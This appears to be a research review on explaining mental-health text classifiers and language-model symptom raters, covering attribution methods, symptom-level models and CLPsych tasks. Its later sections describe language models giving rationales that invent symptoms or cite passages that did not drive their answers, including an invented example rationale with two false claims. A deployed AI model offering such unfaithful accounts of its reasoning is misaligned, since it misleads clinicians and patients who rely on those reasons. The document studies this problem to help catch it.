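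Different methods often pick out different words in the same text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME had the highest average overlap of any pair, at 0.31, while SHAP and an attention-based method had 0.19. In one abstract, the five methods had no word in common. Agreement was higher when the model was more confident. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde checked the 20 words that Integrated Gradients had ranked as strongest for or against dementia. SHAP gave the same direction for 11 of them, close to the 10 expected by chance.

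Explanation methods seem to agree more on depression posts. *PLEX* (2025) reports that its faster method's scores have the same sign as SHAP's for more than 75% of the words in each sentence, and for 98% of those with an importance of at least 0.05. But one version of PLEX is built on SHAP scores and another on LIME scores, so part of the agreement probably comes from the design. The pattern is still believable, since methods can agree about the direction of a few strong words while ranking the others differently. In an example from film reviews in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), most of the heatmaps highlighted roughly the same words, but the average rank correlation was only 0.01.

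LIME and SHAP gave almost identical answers on the invented message because it had only two sentences to score, so they could try every combination. They would probably agree less on clinical interviews, which are much longer, since *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (2019) found that methods generally agree less on longer texts. Scoring phrases may help. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) argues that methods often choose different words from the same phrase, so comparing single words exaggerates their disagreement.

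In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace claimed that "attention is not explanation", partly because attention weights ranked words differently from other methods. Several groups then modified attention so that its rankings matched the others more closely, and presented this as evidence of faithfulness. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that the other methods mostly disagreed with one another too, especially on transformers. Without a known correct ranking, neither a match nor a mismatch with them could show whether attention was faithful. The paper recommended testing faithfulness directly instead.

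Later work has also found problems with using plain attention weights as explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cites four studies that found standard attention methods unable to explain decisions, and notes that attention heads encode much more than importance. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), a method that combines the attention weights of all layers often highlighted punctuation, common words and a marker that the software adds to every text, while Integrated Gradients highlighted adjectives and negations. The paper prefers Integrated Gradients partly because it matches human intuition, which makes its explanations more plausible but not more faithful to the model. A developer who offers a clinic an attention heatmap should have to show that it passes a deletion test.

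*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) suggests that even if a developer could get attribution methods to agree, this would not be enough to show that their explanations are faithful. The researchers changed features inside a sentiment model and measured the effect on its output. How well the methods agreed with each other did not predict how well they agreed with the measured effects. SHAP found sentiment that the researchers had inserted into a text far more often than chance, but it failed to locate sentiment they had deleted. That is worrying for psychiatry, where an absence, such as no mention of pleasure in anything, can be important.

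Some instability in explanations comes from the classifier itself. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) made small changes to texts and to the model's output probabilities, and concluded that the model was the main cause when explanations changed. If swapping one word for a synonym changes what the classifier bases a patient's score on, a better explanation method won't fix it. Models can also rely on different words to reach the same answer. Among posts that all three of Boulila and colleagues' models classified correctly, any two models shared on average only about half of their 20 most influential words. Replacing one classifier with another of equal accuracy could therefore change the explanation a psychiatrist sees.

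### Concepts instead of words

Single words are poor units of explanation for a clinician, and one study cited by Islam and colleagues found that LIME explanations lowered mental health professionals' trust. A newer approach is to look for concepts inside the network. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies this approach to a news classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the classifier's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. The one in this paper had 6,144 features and allowed eight to be active per token. One feature was active on descriptions of sports statistics.

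Their tool ranks the features by how often the classifier is wrong when each is active. If a depression classifier had a feature for relatives' diagnoses that came with many false alarms, the ranking would reveal the fault in the 0.80 across thousands of messages at once. The idea is far from clinical use. Five doctoral students who already knew the method tested the tool, and they could not interpret some of the features. The autoencoder also learns whatever features best reconstruct the network's activity, and these may not include guilt or insomnia.

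## Predicting through symptoms a clinician recognises

When a classifier only highlights words, a psychiatrist has to work out which symptom, if any, each word points to. A symptom-level model first scores symptoms, such as the nine on the PHQ-9, and predicts depression from those scores alone. A psychiatrist can correct a wrong score and see what happens to the prediction.

The table uses invented scores and weights to show how such a model might classify the invented message. Each score, from 0 to 1, is the model's estimate of the probability that the patient reports the symptom.

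| Item | Sentence in the message | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | – | −3.00 |
| Poor sleep | "I haven't slept properly in weeks" | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Guilt or worthlessness | "I feel guilty about everything" | 0.9 | 1.2 | +1.08 |
| Low mood | "I'm not sad, just empty" | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.90 |
| Six other symptoms | None | 0 | – | 0 |
| Sum | | | | −0.12 |

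The probability is 0.47. The sister's diagnosis adds nothing to it, because no item on the PHQ-9 covers relatives. The least certain score is the 0.6 for low mood. If the psychiatrist asks and confirms a low mood, that score becomes 1 and the probability rises to 0.62. If the patient has also lost interest in things, and that symptom has a weight of 1.3, the probability rises to 0.86.

PrISM does much the same with questionnaire answers. A text model has to infer the answers, so its prediction depends on how accurately it identifies the symptoms.

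### Nine symptom detectors

Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, built a model of this type to detect depression in Reddit users. They had no posts labelled with symptoms, so they wrote search patterns for each symptom, such as "can't sleep", and collected matching posts, many of them from 127 mental health forums. They discarded matches in which the writer denied the symptom, imagined it, sounded cheerful or was describing someone else. Their counterexamples included posts that mention sleep without complaining about it, and copies of real complaints with "I" changed to "she".

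Nine small networks on top of BERT each learned to detect one symptom. The researchers then froze these detectors and trained a separate network to predict depression from the symptom scores of a user's successive posts. Without freezing, training on depression labels could make the sleep detector respond to anything that distinguishes users with depression from those without it, and its score would still be labelled "sleep".

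They tested the model on three Reddit collections whose depressed users and controls were recruited in different ways. The averages below come from their results for each pair of collections.

| Model | F1 on the collection it trained on | F1 on the other collections |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without symptoms | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Nine symptom scores | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Nine symptom scores and one free score | 0.69 | 0.41 |
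| Count of pattern matches | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The symptom model did worse than BERT on the collection it was trained on but better on unfamiliar ones, where even a method that counted phrases beat BERT. Most of the symptom model's advantage comes from one training collection, whose controls all came from a general question-and-answer forum. BERT could separate the groups by topic in that collection, and its F1 fell from 0.82 there to 0.15 and 0.22 on the other two. Without that training collection, the averages on unfamiliar data are 0.46 for the symptom model and 0.44 for BERT.

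Part of the gap also comes from a badly placed cut-off. In the transfer where BERT's F1 was 0.15, its AUC was 0.84, against 0.85 for the symptom model, so the two ranked users about equally well. Recalibration might have closed much of the gap in F1. Symptom models transferred modestly better in this study, but only from one part of Reddit to another.

The free score in the third row is a tenth output that could learn anything useful from the depression labels. It raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.73 on the smallest collection. But when the researchers trained on the collection with the question-forum controls and tested on another, it lowered F1 from 0.35 to 0.21, because this single output let the model use shortcuts again.

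On 900 hand-labelled posts, the symptom detectors' F1 ranged from 0.87 for eating problems down to 0.54 for loss of interest. Typical mistakes were sentences such as "I completely lost my interest in him". The depression model still relied heavily on loss of interest, since removing that symptom lowered the model's F1 by 0.13, one of the largest drops for any symptom.

### PsySym

*Symptom Identification for Interpretable Detection of Multiple Mental Disorders* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PsySym, a collection of 8,554 Reddit sentences labelled by people rather than by search patterns. The labels cover 38 symptoms of seven disorders, mostly from the DSM. Annotators judged separately whether a sentence was relevant to a symptom and whether the symptom was present. For example, "I don't have panic attack" is relevant to panic but reports its absence. The 31 volunteers, who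 included psychiatrists, agreed well about relevance (kappa 0.77) but poorly about presence (0.25), so the researchers trained their second model to predict the share of annotators who were uncertain instead of forcing a majority verdict.

They combined the two judgements with a third number:

symptom score = relevance × presence × subject

The subject score is 0.9 if the post seems to be about its writer and 0.1 if it seems to be about someone else. A program classes a post as being about its writer if it contains at least as many first-person words as mentions of other people. In the invented message, suppose the sentence about the sister scores 0.8 for relevance to depressed mood and 0.9 for presence. Its final score should be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07. But the message contains "I" three times and "my" once, against one "sister", so the program would assign a subject score of 0.9, and the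 final score would be 0.65. Counting only the words in that sentence gives a tie, which the program also treats as being about the writer.

The weighting still helped on average. A model using 38 weighted symptom scores per post detected nine disorders with an average F1 of 57.1 out of 100, compared with 55.5 without the weights and 51.5 for a model that used BERT's 768 unnamed numbers. So readable features don't always reduce accuracy. But the test was easier than a psychiatrist's task, because the model only had to distinguish people with one disorder from people who had never posted in a mental health forum. It didn't have to distinguish between disorders, such as depression and bipolar disorder, which would be a harder test of the symptoms.

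Symptom scores also helped expose bad labels. An automatic search had labelled one user with autism, an eating disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. The symptom model found social problems but no change in appetite and no trauma-related fear, so its scores supported only the autism label.

### Language models as symptom raters

A developer can now ask a large language model to fill in the questionnaire from a transcript instead of using the detectors. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) tested how much the answers depend on how the developer asks. Lin gave 11 open-weight models the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews and had them complete the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts. Lin varied the wording, the answer format, the scoring and the part of the conversation shown, which produced 880 "raters".

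The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in total scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Half of the raters flagged a participant who had scored 5 on the questionnaire, below the cut-off of 10. Two models had almost identical AUCs, 0.81 and 0.80, but among 100 such people, of whom 30 would screen positive, the first would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while the second would flag 80 and miss one. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

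Lin's results also cast doubt on the separate symptom scores. Each rater's eight scores were usually very consistent with one another, but raters with more consistent scores were no more accurate. Lin points out that a model can form one overall impression and base all its symptom scores on it. The display would then look like a symptom profile, but a psychiatrist checking it would be checking the same judgement eight times.

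Resetting each rater's cut-off with questionnaire scores from only 40 participants raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut the share of participants on whom raters disagreed from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement is harder to remove, because raters that flag the same number of people still flag different people. The main findings held in 86 further interviews. Licence terms limited Lin to models of up to 21 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. The larger models ranked participants better but were no better calibrated. Today's leading models may well rank participants better still.

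Other studies report near-perfect symptom ratings, largely because of the type of interview they use. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) gave 110 people recruited at a university two interviews, one about the DSM symptoms of depression and one about their life history. Language models predicted the symptom interview's score almost perfectly from its transcript, which contained the participants' answers to the questions that make up the score. Predictions from the life history were less accurate. But both sets of predictions correlated about equally (roughly 0.54) with the participants' PHQ-9 scores, so the near-perfect result mostly showed that the models could extract answers already given in the transcript.

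Tieleman and colleagues conclude that an automated estimate adds little when a clinician has just rated the same conversation, and is most useful for everyday text, where recognised symptoms are also hardest to find. Some systems therefore organise a transcript by theme. *Dep-LLM* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to classify family, work, mental state, medical history and an overall summary as depressive, healthy or neutral, and weights its reason for each judgement by how confidently the model chose its words. It outperformed most of the models its developers compared it with, including commercial ones. But a psychiatrist can't check "work: depressive" against a diagnostic criterion as easily as "poor concentration", and the model's confidence in its wording doesn't guarantee that its judgement of the patient is correct.

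### The CHiRPE pipeline

Fong and colleagues built CHiRPE around an interview called PSYCHS, which clinicians use to identify people at high risk of psychosis. Its standard questions cover 15 symptom domains, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt. The system works in five steps:

1. A program compares the interviewer's words with the standard questions and cuts the transcript into segments, one per domain. Words that are at least 80% similar count as a match. On 50 transcripts that two people had divided by hand, this threshold gave an F1 of 0.82, while 70% gave 0.34.
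2. A small language model, Mistral-7B, summarises each segment in the third person, then revises its draft to add anything it missed.
3. A BERT classifier labels each summary "at risk" or "healthy control", and the majority decides the label for the interview.
4. The program computes SHAP values for the words in the summaries and averages them within each domain.
5. A second language model, Qwen3-4B, writes a short narrative about an influential domain and adds a quotation from the interviewee.

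CHiRPE is only partly a symptom-level model, because it doesn't score how severe a symptom is. A long bar for suspiciousness means that this part of the interview pushed the prediction toward "at risk", which could happen for reasons other than severe suspiciousness. Because the model takes a majority vote across segments, it might also classify a person with one marked symptom and 14 unremarkable segments as healthy.

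Clinicians helped design the newer displays. Then 28 experts, including psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and research assistants, rated seven formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of influential words | 2.18 |
| Transcript or summary with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom domains | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
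| Narratives for several domains | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly preferred sentences to single words. The last four formats did not differ significantly in approval, so a clinic could choose the plain sentences, which need no second language model. In written comments, some experts asked for something even shorter, such as bullet points. One wanted a table of every symptom with its persistence, distress, interference and frequency, which is closer to how a psychiatrist records an assessment.

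The classifier reads Mistral's summaries, so the SHAP values are for Mistral's words, not the patient's. If a patient said "just empty" and the summary read "reports persistent low mood", the display could highlight "persistent", which the patient never said. The ratings could not show this problem, and one expert was unsure whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary. The quotation in the narrative doesn't show which of the patient's words affected the prediction, because Qwen picks it afterwards to illustrate the symptom.

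The summaries don't seem to have improved accuracy either. BERT was 91.8% accurate with segments alone and 91.2% accurate with segments and summaries, while MentalBERT was 91.2% accurate both ways. Summaries shorten the input, but a developer could use only the segments and attach the SHAP values to what the patient said.

Another limitation is that the experts rated how understandable the formats were but were not asked to spot wrong predictions or false reasons. An automatic check classed 6.76% of the statements in Qwen's narratives as contradictions. The questionnaire described CHiRPE as "very exciting" and more than 90% accurate, which may have encouraged generous ratings. Five further ratings of how well each format matched clinical reasoning showed the same pattern, but they have the same problems.

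### Symptoms that the text leaves out

A symptom score of zero can mean that the patient denied the symptom or that nobody brought it up. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) compared ratings from PSYCHS interviews and open conversations with people at high risk of psychosis. When a symptom did not come up in the open conversation, the language model tended to underestimate its severity, especially for mood symptoms. In Lin's experiment, the share of people flagged fell by a median of 27 points when the models were told to rate undiscussed symptoms as absent.

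A model that gives a score of zero to the six symptoms missing from the invented four-sentence message treats them as if the patient had denied each one in an interview. Scoring each symptom as "reported", "denied" or "not mentioned" would avoid this. A model built on the PHQ-8 has no score for thoughts of death, because the PHQ-8 does not include them.

### Information that leaks past the symptom scores

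A concept bottleneck model is a network that must predict through named concepts. The design is meant to stop everything else in the text from reaching the prediction, but it can fail if developers train the symptom detectors and the depression model together. The sleep detector could learn to output 0.90 for most patients who sleep badly and 0.97 for those who also mention a diagnosed relative. A psychiatrist would read both numbers as "poor sleep", but later layers of the network could turn the small gap into a large difference in the prediction.

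*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to contain its concept but does not keep other information out. This also makes corrections unreliable, because changing the sleep score also changes the hidden information about the relative. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that rounding every score to yes or no reduces the leakage but does not eliminate it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measuring how much extra information each score carries about the label and the other concepts.

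Developers often let more information through to the final prediction to gain accuracy. *ShifaMind* (2026), on assigning diagnosis codes to medical records, notes that replacing single scores with longer lists of numbers makes the concepts harder to inspect. In *Heterogeneous Subgraph Network with Prompt Learning for Interpretable Depression Detection*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model complete the 20 items of the Zung depression scale, such as "I [rarely, sometimes, often or always] have trouble sleeping at night". They then added up the answers by frequency, which left four numbers per person that didn't distinguish insomnia from constipation, and combined these with topics and online behaviour.

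Freezing the symptom detectors, as Nguyen and colleagues did, is a simple step that helps keep other information out of their scores. A developer can also have clinicians rate the symptoms in a sample of texts and use those ratings in place of the detectors' scores in the final step. If the detectors' scores predict the diagnosis much better than the clinicians' ratings do, the scores probably contain information beyond the symptoms.

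### Disputed symptom labels

A detector learns to recognise whatever is labelled as a symptom in its training data. *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* (Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias, 2024) examined PRIMATE, a set of 2,003 Reddit posts that crowd workers labelled with the PHQ-9 symptoms. One of the researchers, a practising clinical psychology intern, reread 170 posts to check for loss of interest. She distinguished posts that only mention it, such as "I have no drive to do anything", from posts with clear evidence that the writer used to enjoy something and no longer does.

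Her agreement with the original labels was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.09 for whether a post mentioned the symptom and 0.03 for whether it gave clear evidence. Among the posts that PRIMATE had marked, she found a mention in 27% and clear evidence in 9%. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing someone else's symptom, as with the patient's sister. The true error rate is probably lower, because the researchers picked posts that a classifier had already got wrong. The new labels also rest on one person's judgement. But loss of interest is one of the two core symptoms of depression, and its detector was the weakest in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

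Newer datasets involve clinicians but don't always solve the problem. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Diagnostic Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o marked the passages in PRIMATE posts that showed each symptom, and three clinicians kept the ones they agreed with. This removes wrong passages but can't recover those that GPT-4o missed. In *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025), trained annotators could see each participant's PHQ-8 answers while they wrote symptom summaries of DAIC-WOZ interviews. Their kappa of 0.71 therefore partly reflects their shared access to those answers, and a summary may list a symptom that the interview never revealed.

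Vague concepts are also harder for users to correct. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 members of the public on two tasks. When participants told two sparrow species apart by features such as a striped chest, they were right on 88% of the items where they had changed a concept and 79% of the others. When they judged whether emails were fraudulent by concepts such as time pressure, changing a concept made no difference to their accuracy. About a third of those who could make changes never did. Symptoms such as guilt are more like time pressure than a striped chest, though psychiatrists have more training in recognising them than these participants had with emails.

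### Concepts found automatically

A fixed list of symptoms can't reveal that a classifier depends on something outside the list. Sparse autoencoders instead extract concepts from the network itself, and *Position* (2025) argues that discovering unknown concepts is their best use. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapted the method to classifiers. They checked whether predictions survive when the network runs on the extracted concepts alone, how often removing a concept changes a prediction, and whether the sentences that activate a concept resemble one another. The method needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 example sentences, and they tested it on general text such as news. Someone still has to name each concept, and the most predictive ones may mean nothing to a clinician. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Diverse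 Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore generate several sets of predictive concepts and let an expert choose. On health records, their method found four of five predefined concepts without guidance. For a psychiatrist, discovered concepts are more useful for auditing a classifier before a clinic adopts it than for explaining one patient's score.

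## Checking written reasons produced by language models

A large language model can give a psychiatrist its reasons in ordinary sentences, with no concepts or scores to interpret. Suppose a developer gives one the invented message and asks for a depression score, a reason for it and quotations from the patient. The model outputs 0.80 with this rationale:

> The patient has slept badly for weeks ("I haven't slept properly in weeks"), feels excessive guilt ("I feel guilty about everything") and has a low mood ("I'm not sad, just empty"). They have lost interest in daily life ("I don't enjoy anything anymore") and have a history of depression ("was diagnosed with depression last year").

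Two of the five claims are false. The patient wrote nothing about enjoyment, and the diagnosis is the sister's. Anyone reading the four-sentence message would notice these errors, but a psychiatrist reading a rationale for an hour-long transcript might miss them, because one expects both claims to be true of a depressed patient.

### How the label and the reason come about

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the instructions, the patient's text and whatever the model has already written. If the prompt asks for the score first, the model writes 0.80 before it writes the reason, so the reason can't have influenced the score. The model then writes a reason that is likely to follow this message and a high score. In its training text, loss of interest often appears next to poor sleep and guilt, so the reason may include loss of interest even if the patient didn't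 mention it.

If the prompt asks for the reason before the score, the reason can influence the score, because the model predicts the score from text that includes the reason. But that text also includes the patient's message, so the score may still depend directly on the word "depression".

Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, measured how much written reasoning helped language models estimate the severity of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They gave 11 models transcripts of 1,437 responders to the World Trade Center attacks answering questions about their lives, and compared each estimate with a questionnaire the person had filled in. When they told the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 to think step by step before scoring, the correlation went from 0.43 to 0.41. The same instruction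 helped some models slightly and hurt others. The correlation for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason, rose from 0.39 to 0.42 as its average reasoning grew from about 450 to 2,240 tokens. Even when reasoning helps, the rationale that a user reads is usually a shorter text that the model writes after it has finished reasoning.

Readers tend to believe fluent reasons because this usually serves them well with people. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the instruments for judging clinical reasoning. Those that medical educators use for trainees generally treat what a trainee writes as a meaningful account of their thinking. The reviewers think this assumption is much shakier for a language model, and found that faithfulness was the least well covered of the six aspects of reasoning they considered.

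### MentaLLaMA and the CLPsych tasks

MentaLLaMA (2024), an early attempt to combine mental health labels with written reasons, is a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 trained on reasons that ChatGPT had written for social media posts with known labels. It therefore learned what a reason for a given label sounds like. Its developers examined the quality and consistency of its reasons, but Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang point out in *PIFU* that this gave no evidence on whether the reasons were plausible to people or faithful.

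The CLPsych workshop, which brings together computational linguists and clinical psychologists, moved the field toward quoting posts as evidence. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the workshop's 2024 competition, in which teams received the posts of 125 Reddit users in a forum about suicide, along with the risk level (low, moderate or severe) that experts had assigned to each user. The teams' systems had to highlight the passages that supported the level and summarise the evidence. Two graduate students in clinical psychology had done the same by hand.

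To score the highlights, a program took each passage the students had marked, found the system's most similar passage and averaged the similarities. The best system, which used MentaLLaMA to fill gaps left by simpler models, scored 0.944. A system could also score well by highlighting nearly everything, so the organisers reported a second score that penalises length. If the students marked 20 tokens and a system marked 100, its score is multiplied by 0.2. On this second measure, that system fell to 0.489. The highest score was 0.784, from a team that had ranked twelfth on the first measure.

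It is even easier to score well on summaries. A separate model estimates the probability that a sentence in the system's summary contradicts a sentence in the students' summary, and the score is 1 minus the average over all such pairs. The best team scored 0.979 and the worst 0.873. Sentences on different subjects rarely contradict each other, so a vague summary that never mentioned the person's plans could score close to 1.

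A more basic limitation is that the systems were given the risk level with the data. They looked for evidence to support a rating someone else had made, so their highlights could not be the reasons for it. Chim and colleagues caution that the task cannot show that the evidence explains the risk.

One team tried to report what had driven its own model's predictions. In *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, Preiss and Chen (2024) trained a classifier to predict the risk level, used SHAP to find the phrases that most affected its predictions, and had a language model summarise them. They scored 0.850 on highlights, one of the lowest results, partly because they left the highlights blank for 21 posts. They later read 136 of the highlights and judged 6% irrelevant to suicide risk. But the classifier was right only 51% of the time on four equally common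 classes, so it may well have relied on irrelevant phrases. A system that reveals this scores lower against an expert's choices than one that picks out sensible phrases regardless of what its classifier used.

The 2025 competition asked for evidence of strengths as well as problems. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) covers 14 teams, whose systems read sequences of posts by the same person. The systems had to highlight "maladaptive" states, such as hopelessness, and "adaptive" ones, such as coping or seeking support. They also rated well-being from 1 to 10 and wrote summaries. The best team's recall was 0.64, or 0.50 with the length penalty, on a stricter similarity scale than in 2024. Its recall was 0.68 for maladaptive passages and 0.59 for adaptive ones, and most other teams also had lower recall for adaptive passages. A psychiatrist who relied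 on such a system would miss some of the evidence against a diagnosis. The best well-being ratings were typically off by about 1.4 points, compared with 2.7 for a system that always answered 7.

In 2026 the competition no longer asked for quotations. The announcement that Ali posted for the organisers lists labelling the psychological elements of each post, finding moments of change and writing summaries. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in the labelling task, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.442, compared with 0.247 for the organisers' baseline. The team found that its language models reported too many elements. In one test, a model reported 555 in posts where the annotators had marked 292. The invented "loss of interest" is the same kind of error.

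A separate competition on suicide risk, described in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, did require exact quotations. For each of 378 posts, systems had to give a risk level, quote the words that justified it and identify any of 24 risk and protective factors. A quotation counted as correct if it contained the annotators' passage or lay within it, and was no more than three times as long. The system that came third of 53 scored 0.80 for evidence.

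A system could get part of that score by quoting nothing. Of the 1,635 posts that came with answers, 588 had no marked evidence, and a system gets full marks on such a post if it quotes nothing, so one that never quoted anything would score 0.36. If the test posts had the same mix, the third-placed system scored at least 0.68 on the posts that did contain evidence. That system predicted the risk level first and passed it to the models that chose the quotations. The annotators worked in the same order, picking a level and then marking the words that supported it, but this means that the quotations justify a level the system had already predicted.

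### Does the quoted passage exist?

A developer can check a rationale in three steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort. First, a program searches the patient's text for each quotation and rejects any claim whose quotation is missing. For this to work, the prompt must require exact quotations. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a study of medical questions, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) told the models to copy an unbroken piece of the question exactly, including capitals and punctuation. Without a rule like this, models change what people wrote. Most teams in the 2024 CLPsych competition had to match their systems' highlights back to the posts, because the models had corrected typing errors or made passages up.

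A quotation that matches the message can still mislead if it is too short. "Was diagnosed with depression last year" appears in the message word for word, but it leaves out that the person diagnosed was the writer's sister. Preiss and Chen also found many fragments among their highlights and suggest extending each one to the full sentence. A program can do this.

With recorded interviews, a match shows only that the words are in the transcript. Kaliosis and colleagues transcribed their interviews with speech recognition software and warn that it can omit words, invent text or miss a "not". Some of their participants had read the questions aloud, so the transcripts contained the interview's wording as well as the patient's. A rationale could quote a question about nightmares as if the patient had reported them. The program should therefore search only the patient's answers.

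### Does the passage support the claim?

Someone with clinical training has to judge whether a passage supports a claim, at least for a sample of claims. Kaliosis and colleagues had LLaMA 3.1 write rationales for 50 of their transcripts, then divided the rationales into 359 claims. Three trained graduate students judged whether each claim was grounded in the participant's words and whether the model's inference from those words was correct.

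| Judgement | By majority vote | By at least one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Claim not supported by the participant's words | 3.6% (13 claims) | 9.2% (33 claims) |
| Inference incorrect | 11.4% (41 claims) | 18.9% (68 claims) |

The participant had directly mentioned 88.9% of the claims, and another 6.4% were reasonable to infer. Invented claims were therefore uncommon, and misreadings were about three times as frequent. But psychiatrists read whole rationales, which contain several claims. If errors were spread randomly across claims, about 57% of seven-claim rationales would contain at least one incorrect inference, and 23% would contain at least one unsupported claim. The true shares are lower if the errors cluster in a few difficult transcripts.

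The annotators' agreement was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for grounding and 0.58 for correctness. Any two annotators agreed about grounding on 95% of the claims, but unsupported claims were so rare that they would have agreed on about 91% by chance. If a clinic has one person check rationales, a second person would probably object to different claims.

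The students also judged whether each claim overstated or understated the severity of the participant's symptoms, but they barely agreed (alpha = 0.04), so the researchers dropped the question. People can agree about severity when they judge a whole transcript. Two other graduate students practised on 70 interviews with feedback, then rated 187 transcripts with a reliability of 0.96. A single sentence such as "has frequent nightmares" seems to hold too little information for that judgement, and reviewers can't reliably check the severity that a rationale assigns to each symptom.

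Kaliosis and colleagues describe this as a test of faithfulness, but the students could check only whether the claims matched the transcript. A model could list five accurate symptoms and base its score on something else. The students also judged only what the rationales contained, so a rationale that left out a participant's suicidal thoughts would have passed. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most accurate model in the study, but a different model wrote the rationales.

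Priyadarshana and colleagues propose having psychiatrists and psychologists rate such explanations. Their framework, PIFU, takes its name from plausibility, informativeness, faithfulness and utility. Twelve clinicians would each receive 200 explanations of posts about depression and anxiety and rate them from 1 to 5 in three respects:

- consistency, or whether the explanation fits the post
- reliability, or whether the evidence for the label is trustworthy
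- professionalism, or whether the evidence makes sense psychologically

The clinicians would also write about 100 words of feedback. The ratings are a sensible start because they separate an explanation that misreads the post from one that reads it correctly but draws a poor conclusion.

The formulas that turn the ratings into scores need work. The one for plausibility covers the C explanations written for one post:

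plausibility = (1/C) × (sum of reliability ratings ⊕ sum of professionalism ratings) / (sum of reliability × professionalism)

If ⊕ means ordinary addition, bad explanations can score higher than good ones. Two explanations rated 5 out of 5 throughout would get ½ × (10 + 10) / (25 + 25) = 0.2, while two rated 2 out of 5 throughout would get ½ × (4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5. A clinic that wants to use the ratings could average them instead.

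To measure utility, PIFU multiplies a similar formula by how closely the clinician's feedback resembles the explanation. But a clinician who writes "it wrongly claims that the patient has lost interest in daily life" uses much the same words as the explanation while rejecting it.

PIFU rightly measures faithfulness without relying on clinicians. It runs a small classifier such as MentalBERT on the post with and without the explanation, and counts the explanation as faithful if the classifier's feature attributions barely change. However, Mistral-7B or Gemma-7B writes the explanations, so the test examines a different model from the one that wrote them. An irrelevant explanation would also pass if the classifier ignored it.

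### Does changing the passage change the answer?

The third check is the deletion test that developers apply to word scores, except that here the rationale determines what is deleted. Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that had tried it on language models' reasons. The two studies below both used multiple-choice questions from MedQA in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These are general medical questions, so the results may not carry over to depression or psychosis.

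Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. The models answered between 86% and 92% correctly and gave up to five steps of reasoning, each with a quotation. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. Blanking out a passage corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the cited steps often played no part in producing the answer. That comparison is weak because ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and for the other two models the difference could be due to chance.

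*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 questions. Each model cited clinical concepts as reasons for its answer. The researchers deleted one cited concept from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as a real cause if the answer changed. They counted 23.3% of the cited concepts as real causes. They also asked each question ten times without deleting anything, to measure how often a model changes its answer anyway.

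| Model | Correct answers | Repeat runs that gave a different answer | Deletions that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 4% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 9% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 82% | 8% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 17% | 28% |
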